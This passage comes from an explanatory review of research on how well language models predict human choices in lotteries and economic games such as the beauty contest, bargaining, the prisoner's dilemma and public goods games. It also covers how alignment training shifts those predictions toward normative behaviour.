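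Language models that answered without reasoning first were less rational but no more accurate. Without reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the rational benchmark fell from 0.93 to 0.41, but its correlation with people's choices fell only from 0.64 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of decision-making to the answers it gave without reasoning. The best fit suggests that GPT-4 Turbo mostly predicted roughly rational choices and otherwise ignored the probabilities, whereas people tend to distort them.

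The prompt may have contributed to the rational predictions. It described people choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which could reasonably mean picking the option with the higher expected value. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o made less rational predictions, which were closer to what people had chosen.

### What models infer from other people's choices

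Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from a person's choice to their preferences. They adapted an experiment by Jern and colleagues in which people ranked 47 choices made by somebody else according to how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular candy. Someone who takes one candy over a bag of two others probably likes it more than someone who had nothing else to take. In a second version, the items were electric shocks, and the chooser picked the least bad option.

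With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks. The human ranking for candies correlated at 0.98 with a model that assumes the chooser is rational. So people also interpret others' choices as more rational than choices usually are, and GPT-4o's predictions match what people expect of one another better than what people actually do. A model's predictions could therefore seem plausible to a human reader even when they are wrong.

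The study had no human forecasters for the choices between gambles, so we cannot tell whether people would have done better than the models. Liu and colleagues cite Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than those others actually are. Human forecasters might therefore make a milder version of the models' error.

None of these choices were strategic, because a gamble's payoff depends on chance and the person choosing has no opponent to think about. The results are relevant to forecasting how reliably people choose what is best for them given what they believe, but they don't measure how many steps of reasoning a model predicts people will take.

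The models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently. Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin (2026) tested several generations of models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to document human biases. As models became larger and more advanced, their answers became more human-like in tasks about preferences, but the advanced models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. The models gave their own answers rather than forecasting people's. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares reasoning and conversational models on risky choices, also finds systematic gaps between models and people.

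### Recorded moves in economic games

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, mostly on games with other players. It uses 12,685 choices by 6,279 people, drawn from records dating from 2015 to 2023 on MobLab, an online platform for economics games. Besides the beauty contest, the games include dividing money, trusting a partner with an investment, paying into a common project and the prisoner's dilemma. In one game, the player has no opponent and decides how many of 100 boxes to open, earning a point for each but losing everything if one of them contains a bomb.

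The 20 models include 14 general-purpose ones, among them Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other six had further training on records of human behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced one of these six, Centaur. Its training data contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

BehaviorBench has twelve tasks. Three are about moves in games, three are about answers to a personality survey, and three require the model to give a person's personality scores or age. In another, the model plays the beauty contest, and the last two test knowledge of research and economics.

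Huang and colleagues score most of the tasks in two ways. Individual accuracy is how well a model predicts one person's choice. For games, they measure it by the average gap between prediction and choice, with every game rescaled to 0–100. Distributional accuracy is how well the model's predictions, taken together, match the spread of choices in the population. They measure this by how far the model's answers would have to shift, on average, to match the human distribution.

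| Task | What the model sees | Best individual error | Best distributional error | Lowest error to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | The rules | – | 16.3 (Socrates-Llama3-8B-SFT) | 2.0 |
| Next move | The rules and the person's earlier rounds | 17.7 (Claude Opus 5) | 6.9 (GPT-4.1) | 1.5 |
| First move in a new game | The person's moves in other games | 24.8 (Socrates-Qwen-14B-DPO) | 10.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1.1 |

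The last column applies to the distributional errors. It gives the distance that remains when the researchers compare the human choices with random resamples of themselves. (Socrates is a family of models trained on social-science data.)

Errors vary widely between games. For the next guess in a beauty contest, the best individual error was 10.0, and every general-purpose model came within two points of it, helped by a prompt that listed the group's earlier averages. When the models predicted a person's first guess from that person's moves in other games, the best error was 19.7, and GPT-5.6 Terra's was 30.4. In the survey tasks, even when given a person's other answers, the best model, Claude Opus 5, predicted only 49% of the hidden answers on a five-point scale.

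Huang and colleagues call these tasks prediction and simulation, but their game prompts are closer to instructions to play. The prompts include the sentence "You are a player who is playing an economics game", the rules and a question about what the model would choose. The prompt for a first move doesn't mention people. A model that tried to win would be following the instructions but would still score badly.

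The researchers also asked the models directly, in a single question, to forecast how the whole population would choose. Most general-purpose models did much better this way than when they answered as players. Over all the games, Claude Opus 5's distributional error for first moves fell from 26.7 to 8.9, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 24.9 to 6.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 21.3 to 5.4. These models can evidently predict people's choices better than their answers as players suggest. Centaur's error rose from 16.9 to 32.3, so it can produce human-like choices one at a time but cannot describe them well.

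The older models that Liu and colleagues tested gained less from the same change. When GPT-4o reasoned about percentages instead of one person's choice, its correlation with expected value fell from 0.94 to 0.85, but its correlation with people's choices did not improve.

### Right on average, wrong about the spread

Huang and colleagues examined seven models that ranked near the top on at least one kind of accuracy. The six general-purpose models understated how much people differ: the standard deviation of their predictions was 0.53 to 0.70 times the human standard deviation, compared with 0.93 for Centaur. The best general-purpose models predicted the human average more accurately than Centaur did. Claude Opus 5 was off by 0.26 human standard deviations and Centaur by 0.38, but GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.46. These figures are averages over nine tasks, only three of which involve games.

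The per-game results suggest that some models did not vary their answers. In the bomb game, 12 of the 20 models had exactly the same distributional error for first moves, 17.7 points, which is unlikely unless they all gave the same answer every time. That answer was probably 50 boxes, which maximises the expected score but is also the middle of the range. In the prisoner's dilemma, all three Claude models had an error of 57.0, as they would if they always made the same choice and 57% of people made the other.

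Giving the same answer every time can still predict individuals best. In the bomb game, the lowest individual error when models had seen a person's moves in other games was again 17.7, the same as for the fixed answer, so no model did better by tailoring its predictions to each person. Centaur had the lowest distributional error in that task, 5.3, but its individual error was 29.5.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a third of the players in a large beauty contest guess 20, a third guess 35 and a third guess 50, and a forecaster cannot tell who belongs to which group. One forecaster predicts 35 for everybody, and another draws a prediction at random from 20, 35 and 50 for each player:

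| Forecast | Average | Individual error | Distributional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 for everybody | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Random draw for each player | 35 | 13.3 | 0 |

The second forecaster describes the population perfectly but makes larger errors on individuals, because it often predicts 50 for somebody who guesses 20. A benchmark that reported only individual errors would rank the first forecaster higher, even though it ignores the differences between people.

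Whether the missing spread hurts a player depends on the game. In a large contest with p = 2/3, both forecasts give a target of 23.3, so a player who expects everybody to guess 35 does almost as well as one who forecasts the spread correctly. An error in the average does more harm. A player who expects an average of 25 instead of 35 will guess 16.7, nearly seven points below the target, even if their forecast has the right spread.

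In the 11–20 game, the reverse can happen. Suppose half of the opponents ask for 20 and half ask for 16. The average request is 18, and a player who expects everybody to ask for 18 will ask for 17. Nobody asks for 18, so this player never gets the bonus and earns 17. A player who knew about the two groups would ask for 19 and get the bonus half the time, earning 29 on average, which is 12 shekels more than the player who correctly forecast only the average.

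In some games, knowing the average choice doesn't help a player. *Not Yet* (2026) reports tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed budget over several contests and tries to outspend the opponent in as many as possible. Players divided 100 trips among nine states, so everyone averaged 11.1 trips per state, and a player could only gain by anticipating how opponents would distribute their trips. The human strategies were varied and did better than those of the language models, which clustered around a few obvious numbers. In one tournament, 89% of the models' allocations ended in 0, 1 or 2. The tournaments tested how the models played, not how well they forecast, but opponents can easily exploit such uniform play.

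Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that a model standing in for people must reproduce the whole spread of their reasoning depths.

### Training on behavioural data

The general-purpose models in BehaviorBench were all trained to follow instructions, which may narrow the range of their answers. Further training on human choices can widen that range again. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, the small Qwen3-4B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, on about 649,000 examples from the same kinds of games, surveys and research papers. The test included no one whose choices were in the training data.

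Distributional scores improved by 46% to 63%, but individual scores improved by only 4% to 12%. The difference makes sense because a model can learn how a population chooses from the rules of a game and a record of past players alone. To predict one person's choices, it also needs information about how that person differs from the rest, and a few earlier moves or survey answers may provide little of that.

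Most of the test games were also in the training data, so the gains mainly show that a model can learn to predict how new people will play a game it was trained on. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that agreement between a model's choices and people's does not show that both respond to the same features of a problem. A model that matches people in one setting could therefore fail when the setting changes, as in an unfamiliar game.

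### Win rates in the beauty contest

BehaviorBench's one playing task puts the model into 1,000 recorded beauty contests with p = 2/3. The model receives the group's averages from earlier rounds and picks a whole number for the next round. The table compares selected models' win rates in this task with their distributional errors for first guesses from the separate task described above.

| Model | Contests won | Distributional error for first guesses |
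|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 25.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% | 15.3 |
| Centaur | 4% | 15.7 |

Huang and colleagues describe a 17% win rate as evidence that the benchmark is hard, but they do not report how many people were in each group or how often the human players won. If tied winners share the win, the average player in a group of n wins 1/n of the time. A win rate of 17% would be below average in a group of five, about average in a group of six and three times the average in a group of 18. GPT-5.4's 8% would be above average in a group of 13 or more. These rates are therefore not enough to determine whether any of these models plays better or worse than people.

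The results can be used to compare the models, since all of them faced the same contests. With 1,000 contests, a one-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be. GPT-4.1 is an older, standard model, while GPT-5.4 and both versions of GPT-5.6 are reasoning models. General ability in economics does not explain the order, since GPT-5.4 correctly answered 96% of the benchmark's questions from the International Economics Olympiad and GPT-4.1 only 78%.

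The first guesses offer a possible explanation. If a model always guesses 0, its distributional error equals the average human guess. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra both have an error of exactly 35.5, close to the average of 36.7 among Nagel's students, so they probably guessed 0 almost every time. If people average 35.5, the target is about 23.7. These models may have guessed as if their opponents would reason all the way to equilibrium, but the prompt for the first guess did not say that the other players were human. The models may also have adjusted in the playing task, where they were given earlier averages, which were well above 0.

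Llama and Centaur lose even more often, although their first guesses are closer to people's. A player who imitates the group well usually guesses near its average, but the target is a third below that average.

### A predictor trained on strategic choices

People's choices might simply be too erratic for anyone to forecast well. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, give good evidence against this, at least for populations. They generated 2,416 small games and collected 93,460 decisions from people they had recruited online. Each game has two players with two options each, and the participants played 20 games against changing opponents, without learning the results in between. In this example from the study, the first number in each cell is the payoff to "you":

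| | Other chooses C | Other chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| You choose B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

A level-1 player assumes the opponent is equally likely to choose C or D. Option A is then worth 23.5 on average and B 24.5, so B is barely better. A level-2 player works out that a level-1 opponent prefers C, which is worth 11 on average compared with 4.5 for D. If the opponent chooses C, B yields 34 and A only 17.

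To allow for mistakes, Zhu and colleagues assume that people choose the better option more often when its advantage is larger:

share choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × (value of A − value of B)))

A higher η means fewer mistakes. With an η of 0.1, picked here for illustration, 48% of level-1 players would choose A, compared with 15% of level-2 players who are certain that the other will choose C. (The researchers' full model also allows for dislike of risk.)

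In a 2024 preprint, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues compared theories of this kind with a neural network that learned directly from the data. The network receives the eight payoffs of a game and predicts the share of people who will choose A. Its typical miss was 8.5 percentage points, calculated as the square root of the squared error in the preprint's tables. About 39 people played each game, so chance alone would make even a perfect forecast miss by around 6.5 points.

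In these games, Nash equilibrium predictions were typically off by 40 points, compared with 30 for predicting a 50–50 split in every game. A level-1 model that accounted for players' mistakes and risk aversion reduced the error to about 15 points.

Zhu and colleagues did not test language models on these games, so the network's errors are not directly comparable with those in BehaviorBench. The network also had the advantage of training on thousands of similar games with players from the same pool. It forecasts the share of people who choose each option, which is easier than predicting what each individual will choose. If 70% of people choose A, a forecaster who knows this exactly and predicts A for everyone will still be wrong for 30% of them.

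The researchers then looked for what the network had learned that the theories lacked. They scored each theory by its completeness, where 0% means no better than the 50–50 forecast and 100% means as good as the network. The level-1 model reached 82%. Completeness rose to 96% with a model that kept everyone at level 2 but let the amount of error vary from game to game, both in people's own choices and in what they expect from others. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added only one more point.

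Most of the improvement came from accounting for people's own mistakes, which were more common in some games than in others. The researchers built an index of game complexity from features such as the number of reasoning steps to equilibrium and how unequal the payoffs are. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer to choose in games that scored higher on this index and were less sure they had chosen well. A good forecast therefore has to allow for how hard the game is for the people playing it, because assuming the same level of rationality in every game will overestimate it in some and underestimate it in others.

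## How training changes a model's picture of human behaviour

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first train a base model only to continue text, using a huge collection of writing. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, which turns it into an aligned model. Nearly all the models in the experiments described so far were aligned. A base model might predict people better, because human writing contains a lot of bluffing and revenge and developers haven't yet trained the model to behave well.

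*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this idea on 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an aligned model from the same developer. The models come from 23 families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and range from about 0.1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

### Base and aligned models compared

The researchers used 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated game:

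| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a split of a sum that usually loses value with each delay | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who profits from every sale, good product or bad | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or trade with somebody else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
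| Matrix games | Which of two options to pick, given a table of payoffs | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

The matrix games are the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. The data for both games come from *Playing repeated games with large language models*, in which Akata, Schulz and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds of each.

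For every decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing the rules, the person's role and the history of the game, which ended just before the word that recorded the decision. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gives "accept" 54%, "reject" 36% and all other words 10%, the forecast probability that the person accepts is 54/90, or 60%. The models generated no text, so they could not reason before answering.

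The researchers then calculated the correlation between each model's forecasts and what people did. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. Base models won 213 comparisons and lost 22.

The prompt format does not explain the base models' advantage. Base models received plain text and aligned models received their usual chat format. But base models still won about five times as often as aligned models when both received plain text, and also when both received the chat format. In bargaining and negotiation, the researchers also told the models to predict what a participant had decided, and base models won 105 to 3.

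The result changed when there was no history to learn from:

| Setting | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

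The first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion could be due to chance, but the lead in bargaining is too large to be chance. The one-shot games come from Zhu and colleagues. The lotteries are choices between two gambles, with no opponent.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment gives models a normative bias, a tendency to predict what people ought to do. This makes predictions more accurate where people behave roughly as game theory recommends, and less accurate once people start to reward and punish each other for earlier moves. Another explanation could also account for much of the pattern. Base models are trained to continue text, so they may adapt faster than aligned models to a player's earlier choices, for example by predicting that someone who has bought in most rounds will probably buy again. This would improve their predictions from the second round onwards, even if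 they did not represent reciprocity or revenge at all.

### The size of the difference

Win counts don't show how large the differences were. Base models won 81 to 13 in the matrix games, but the median gap in correlation between base and aligned models was only 0.04 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.11 for those with 14 billion or more. The gaps were much larger in bargaining (0.22 and 0.36) and negotiation (0.35 and 0.43). Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had a correlation of 0.45 with people's bargaining decisions as a base model and −0.03 as an aligned model. That 0.45 is among the best bargaining results in the study, so even the best base models left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

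The count of 213 to 22 also leaves out about half of the possible comparisons. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair of models from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, or if both had correlations below 0.3. With all 480 comparisons included, base models still won 380 to 100.

The researchers put the probability of such a lopsided result arising by chance at less than 1 in 10^40, but their calculation treats all 235 comparisons as independent. Qwen models account for 97 of them, and some pairs share a model, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the comparisons were independent.

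Correlation also doesn't measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. Suppose people accept 60% of small offers and 80% of large ones. One model forecasts 5% and 25%, and another forecasts 71% and 69%. The first model's forecasts are both 55 points too low and the second's are each only 11 points off, but the first has the higher correlation because it ranks the offers correctly.

In one-shot games, Shapira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the Nash equilibrium and people's choices, and they describe behaviour in these games as reasonably close to equilibrium theory. But Zhu and colleagues found that equilibrium predictions for the same games were less accurate than a constant 50–50 forecast.

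Another problem with the one-shot result is that the reported figures appear inconsistent. Shapira and colleagues report that 71 pairs passed the 0.3 filter in these games, but the study's table for individual pairs lists no correlation above 0.16 between any model's forecasts and people's choices. Either the table contains an error or they used a different filter for these games. Until this is cleared up, the 57 to 14 result deserves less weight than the others.

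*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) scored models by how much probability they gave to the answers people chose in psychology experiments, using transcripts from 208,021 participants. This score does penalise forecasts for being too high or too low. Base models did better again, but the differences were small. Training to follow instructions lowered the fit to people's answers by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and training to reason lowered it by 0.14. The drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

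Unlike Shapira and colleagues, Binz and colleagues found no type of experiment in which aligned models did better overall. The difference in scoring may explain this, since an overconfident model loses many points when it is wrong but can still have a high correlation. The transcripts also cover whole sessions, so a model usually sees many of a person's earlier answers before predicting the next one. Most of these predictions are therefore more like predicting the later rounds of a game than the first.

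Shapira and colleagues' results may not apply to closed models. All 120 pairs they tested are open-weight, because the developers of the leading closed models do not release the base versions. The base models' advantage grew with size up to 72 billion parameters, which suggests but does not prove that it would persist in larger models.

The people in the study also played against language models, such as GPT-4. In the first three games the interface gave the opponent a human name, and in the matrix games the researchers told people they might face a person or a machine. Their decisions were real, but people might behave differently over ten rounds with another person.

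### How approval changes the probabilities

Shapira and colleagues attribute the bias to the way developers train models on human approval. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to estimate a reward r for each answer, such that

share preferring A to B = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

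If 70% prefer A, its reward is higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

The developers then adjust the probability π(y) that the model gives to each answer y. They want a high average reward, but a model that pursues nothing else tends to find answers that exploit mistakes in the reward estimates. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities π₀(y), and maximise

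average of r(y) − β × average of ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The number β sets the price of moving away. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a large β keeps the model close to its starting point, while a small β concentrates it on the answers with the highest reward. (The starting point is usually a base model that has already had some training on example answers.)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

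π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results.

Take a person in a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose opponent has just defected. Suppose the starting model correctly predicts that 40% of people cooperate in this situation and 60% defect, while 70% of raters prefer the cooperative answer. The starting odds of cooperation are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and training multiplies them by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β):

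| β | Odds multiplied by | Predicted cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 40% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 78% |
| 0.25 | 29.6 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 4,784 | 99.97% |

When β is 0.5 or lower, the model favours cooperation even more strongly than the raters do. Without any penalty, a 51% majority among raters is enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this extreme case preference collapse and show that it can happen even if the reward captures the raters' preferences perfectly.

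The formula can also widen the range of predictions. If the starting model had given cooperation a probability of only 10%, training with a β of 0.5 would raise it to 38%, which is closer to an even split. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that whether the trained model's predictions end up less varied than people's behaviour depends on the reward, the starting model and the people in question.

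A bigger gap in the explanation is that raters judge how a chatbot answers its users. They might dislike a chatbot that recommends revenge but still approve of one that correctly predicts it. The formula explains the results only if a preference for cooperative answers carries over into forecasts of what other people will do. Shapira and colleagues did not measure the rewards for different moves, so this remains a guess.

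Binz and colleagues rule out the simpler explanation that training only increased the probability models gave to the answers they already rated most likely. If that were the only change, the models would have predicted people's choices correctly as often as before. They did so less often, which fits a change in which answer they rate most likely, as in the table above.

Another possibility is that aligned models keep their knowledge of people but use it less when they answer in somebody's place. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and their aligned versions on 59 survey questions about the economy. The models either answered as respondents or estimated the percentage of people who would give each answer.

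For the largest pair, with 32 billion parameters, these are the shares of answers that would have to move to another category to match the real survey:

| Task | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering as respondents | 27% | 43% |
| Estimating percentages | 22% | 19% |

The base model was better at imitation, and the aligned model was slightly better at forecasting. When the aligned models answered as members of demographic groups, the differences between groups were about twice as large as they really are. Claude and GPT-4o similarly exaggerated the gap between novices and experts in the beauty contest.

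Reading the probability of the next word is closer to imitation than to forecasting, because the prompt puts the model in the player's position. Shapira and colleagues' results may therefore be weak evidence of how well an aligned model would answer if asked what percentage of people accept a given offer. In BehaviorBench, recent aligned models were far more accurate when they forecast a whole population directly than when they answered as players.

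### Too rational or too cooperative

"Normative" can cover two different errors. A model can overestimate how rational people are, meaning how well they work out which choice has the highest payoff, or how fair or cooperative they are. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always has the higher payoff, so a model that overestimates rationality will predict too much defection, while one that overestimates goodwill will predict too much cooperation. If a model makes both errors, they could cancel out and make its average prediction correct by accident.

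The clearest evidence that models expect too much rationality comes from Liu and colleagues' gambles, where nobody else is affected and fairness plays no part. Shapira and colleagues' one-shot games are weaker evidence. Alignment moved forecasts towards the Nash equilibrium, raising their average correlation with it from 0.28 for base models to 0.41 for aligned models. But people's own choices had a correlation of 0.62, so on this measure the aligned models predicted behaviour that was less in line with equilibrium than what people actually did.

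The low correlations in the repeated games show that the aligned models are bad at predicting when people will accept or cooperate, but not whether the models overestimate how often people do so. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the cause is the raters' preference for cooperative and fair answers. This is plausible, but showing it would require comparing the models' average forecast with people's average choice.

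Most of the direct evidence for excessive cooperation comes from how models play, not from how they predict others will play. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more inclined to cooperate than people and varied less in their behaviour. But Akata and colleagues found that models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and Teo cites two studies in which models trained to reason contributed less to common projects. Training for approval may well make models more cooperative, and training for correct answers less so. Knowing that a model is "aligned" is therefore not enough to predict which error it will make.

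### Why the lotteries seem to contradict earlier results

Aligned models beat base models at predicting people's choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28. Liu and colleagues found that aligned models greatly overestimate how often people choose the gamble with the higher expected value, but did not test base models. The two results are compatible because an aligned model can overestimate how rational people are and still predict their choices better than its base version does.

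The lotteries were also different. Shapira and colleagues illustrate them with amounts and percentages, but their data come from *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025), where people read descriptions without numbers. In one choice, the first option paid 1 for certain, and the second paid 5 with a probability of 23% and 2 otherwise. The second always paid more, but people read only that the first was consistent but offered no surprisingly high rewards, and that the second suited risk-takers hoping for a larger gain, so a sensible person could choose either.

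Marantz and Plonsky note that with such descriptions "almost any behavior may be considered 'rational'". The descriptions give people no expected values to calculate, so a model can't overestimate their ability to do so. The aligned models may lead just because they are better at judging which description sounds more attractive, so their lead is not evidence that they predict better where people follow the theory of rational choice.

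Whether the base model predicts better also depends on the model family. In all five Qwen pairs with at least 32 billion parameters, the base model predicted the lottery choices better. For Qwen2-72B, the correlations were 0.81 for the base model and 0.72 for the aligned one. But for Yi-34B, which is similar in size to the smaller of these Qwen models, the aligned model did better, with a correlation of 0.82 against 0.48 for the base model.

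### Changing the settings of a model

Someone who wants human-like players could try to undo these changes by adjusting how a model runs. Teo tested this with Qwen 2.5 models in a public goods game. Groups of four play ten rounds, and in each round every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays every member 0.4 tokens, so contributing one costs the giver 0.6 tokens and earns the group 1.6. People typically start by giving about half their tokens and give less as the game goes on. In the Swiss data Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round.

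Teo varied five things:

- the size of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (six sizes)
- the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words (five values)
- quantisation, which saves memory by storing the parameters less precisely (four or eight bits)
- whether the model was a base model or had been trained to follow instructions
- whether the prompt described the game in neutral, cooperative or competitive terms

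Instruction training had the largest effect on the first contribution, and trained models gave more than base models. In the final round, trained models with the neutral prompt gave between 8 and 16 tokens on average, depending on their size, while Teo's benchmark for people is about 3. This is fairly direct evidence that trained models cooperate too much, although they were playing the game, not predicting what people would do.

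In Teo's comparison, the effect of instruction training cannot be fully separated from the effect of prompt wording. Teo asked the trained models to decide how many tokens to contribute, but gave base models an unfinished sentence about what a participant "places" in the pot. Shapira and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing both kinds of model on identical prompts.

First contributions varied more at higher temperatures and in larger models. The wording of the game had no effect on average, though competitive wording lowered contributions in larger models and raised them in smaller ones.

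Quantisation had no measurable effect in this game either, but it did in one part of Teo's separate beauty contest. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 with four-bit storage and 44.5 with eight-bit storage. An experimenter who used only the four-bit version could have mistaken a side effect of compression for deep strategic reasoning.

No single combination of settings came close to the human distribution of contributions. For any given amount, we can compare the share of people who gave that much or less with the share of model players who did. The largest gap between these shares averaged 40 to 52 percentage points, depending on model size. Mixing players with different settings increased the spread of contributions on Teo's measure from 0.109 for a single combination to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. A mixed group can contain several types of player, as a group of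 people does, whereas raising the temperature only scatters choices around one typical answer.

But the models' contributions rose slightly over time, on average, at every model size, whereas people's fall. The models' contributions fell in only a few combinations, all using the 3-billion-parameter model with competitive wording. Teo concludes that the models pick a level of play that suits the type of game and then stick to it without revising their beliefs about the other players.

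The lack of a decline does not by itself show this, because each group consisted of four copies of the same model. Suppose every player gives 6 tokens plus half of what the others gave on average in the previous round. If all four start at 12, they will give 12 in every round, even though each is responding to the others. In human groups, some players give little from the start, and the rest then give less. When the prompt stated what the others would give, Teo's largest model contributed between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token, about the same as people who cooperate conditionally.

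Two other tests support Teo's conclusion better. When the prompt announced the final round, the largest model contributed its usual amount at four of the five temperatures, whereas people tend to give less at the end. In another version, players could pay to punish others after seeing their contributions. The option to punish raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but the models' contributions fell by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens. Some smaller models mostly punished the players who had given the most, and did so in the first round, before anyone had punished these models.

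## Whether models can reason to the right depth

A player can mispredict an opponent by calculating badly or by assuming the wrong depth of reasoning. Suppose an opponent in the 11–20 game takes two steps of reasoning and asks for 18. One player knows that the opponent takes two steps but miscalculates and expects 17. Another calculates correctly but assumes that the opponent takes four steps, and so expects 16. A calculator would help the first player, but the second needs to know more about opponents.

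Most of the experiments so far cannot separate these errors, partly because of the games they use.

### Why famous games are poor tests

Kader and Lee's results with p = 4/3 suggested that models may recall the solutions of famous games instead of reasoning. Researchers can check for this by inventing games or changing the payoffs of familiar ones.

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, tables of random payoffs with no names or stories. In each game, one player won what the other lost, and the model had to give equilibrium probabilities for both. An answer counted as a success if the amounts each player could gain by changing strategy added up to less than a fifth of the payoff range.

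The model solved textbook games perfectly. With random payoffs, it succeeded in 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even though the researchers counted the best of four attempts. Showing it three solved examples lowered its success in the smallest games to 10%. A simple rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, succeeded in 72% of those games.

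Training on solved games with two or three options raised the model's success rate on games with five options from 2% to 61%, so it could learn a method that also worked on larger games. But these results come from one small model, and they only test calculation, because a model can find an equilibrium without predicting what a particular opponent will do.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large, on altered versions of the prisoner's dilemma and rock–paper–scissors. Renaming the options mostly affected the weaker models, such as Mistral Large. Changing the payoffs caused the models more difficulty.

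In one version of rock–paper–scissors, paper's win over rock counted triple. In equilibrium, players choose scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, because the triple payoff makes paper more attractive and scissors beats paper. Many models still played all three about equally often, which is the equilibrium in the ordinary game. An opponent who noticed could have played paper every time and gained an average of two-thirds of a point per round.

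*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) argues for generating new games automatically, because results from a fixed set of famous games may not carry over to the auctions and marketplaces where companies use these models.

A new game can still be a poor test of depth if several depths lead to the same choice. For example, in a negotiation, two players might each claim part of a pool of ten items and get nothing if their claims total more than ten. If a level-0 player claims 7, a level-1 player claims the remaining 3. A level-2 player expects the other to claim 3 and so claims 7, the same as the level-0 player. Similarly, in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, every player from level 1 upwards defects.

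This makes some published estimates of depth hard to interpret. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimated the average number of reasoning steps for 22 models in 13 games, from 30 plays of each game. It used a version of the cognitive hierarchy in which players at higher levels also make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's o1 had an estimated depth of 4.74 in a basic competitive game but only 0.14 in a game of the prisoner's dilemma type. The low figure may just mean that o1 cooperated.

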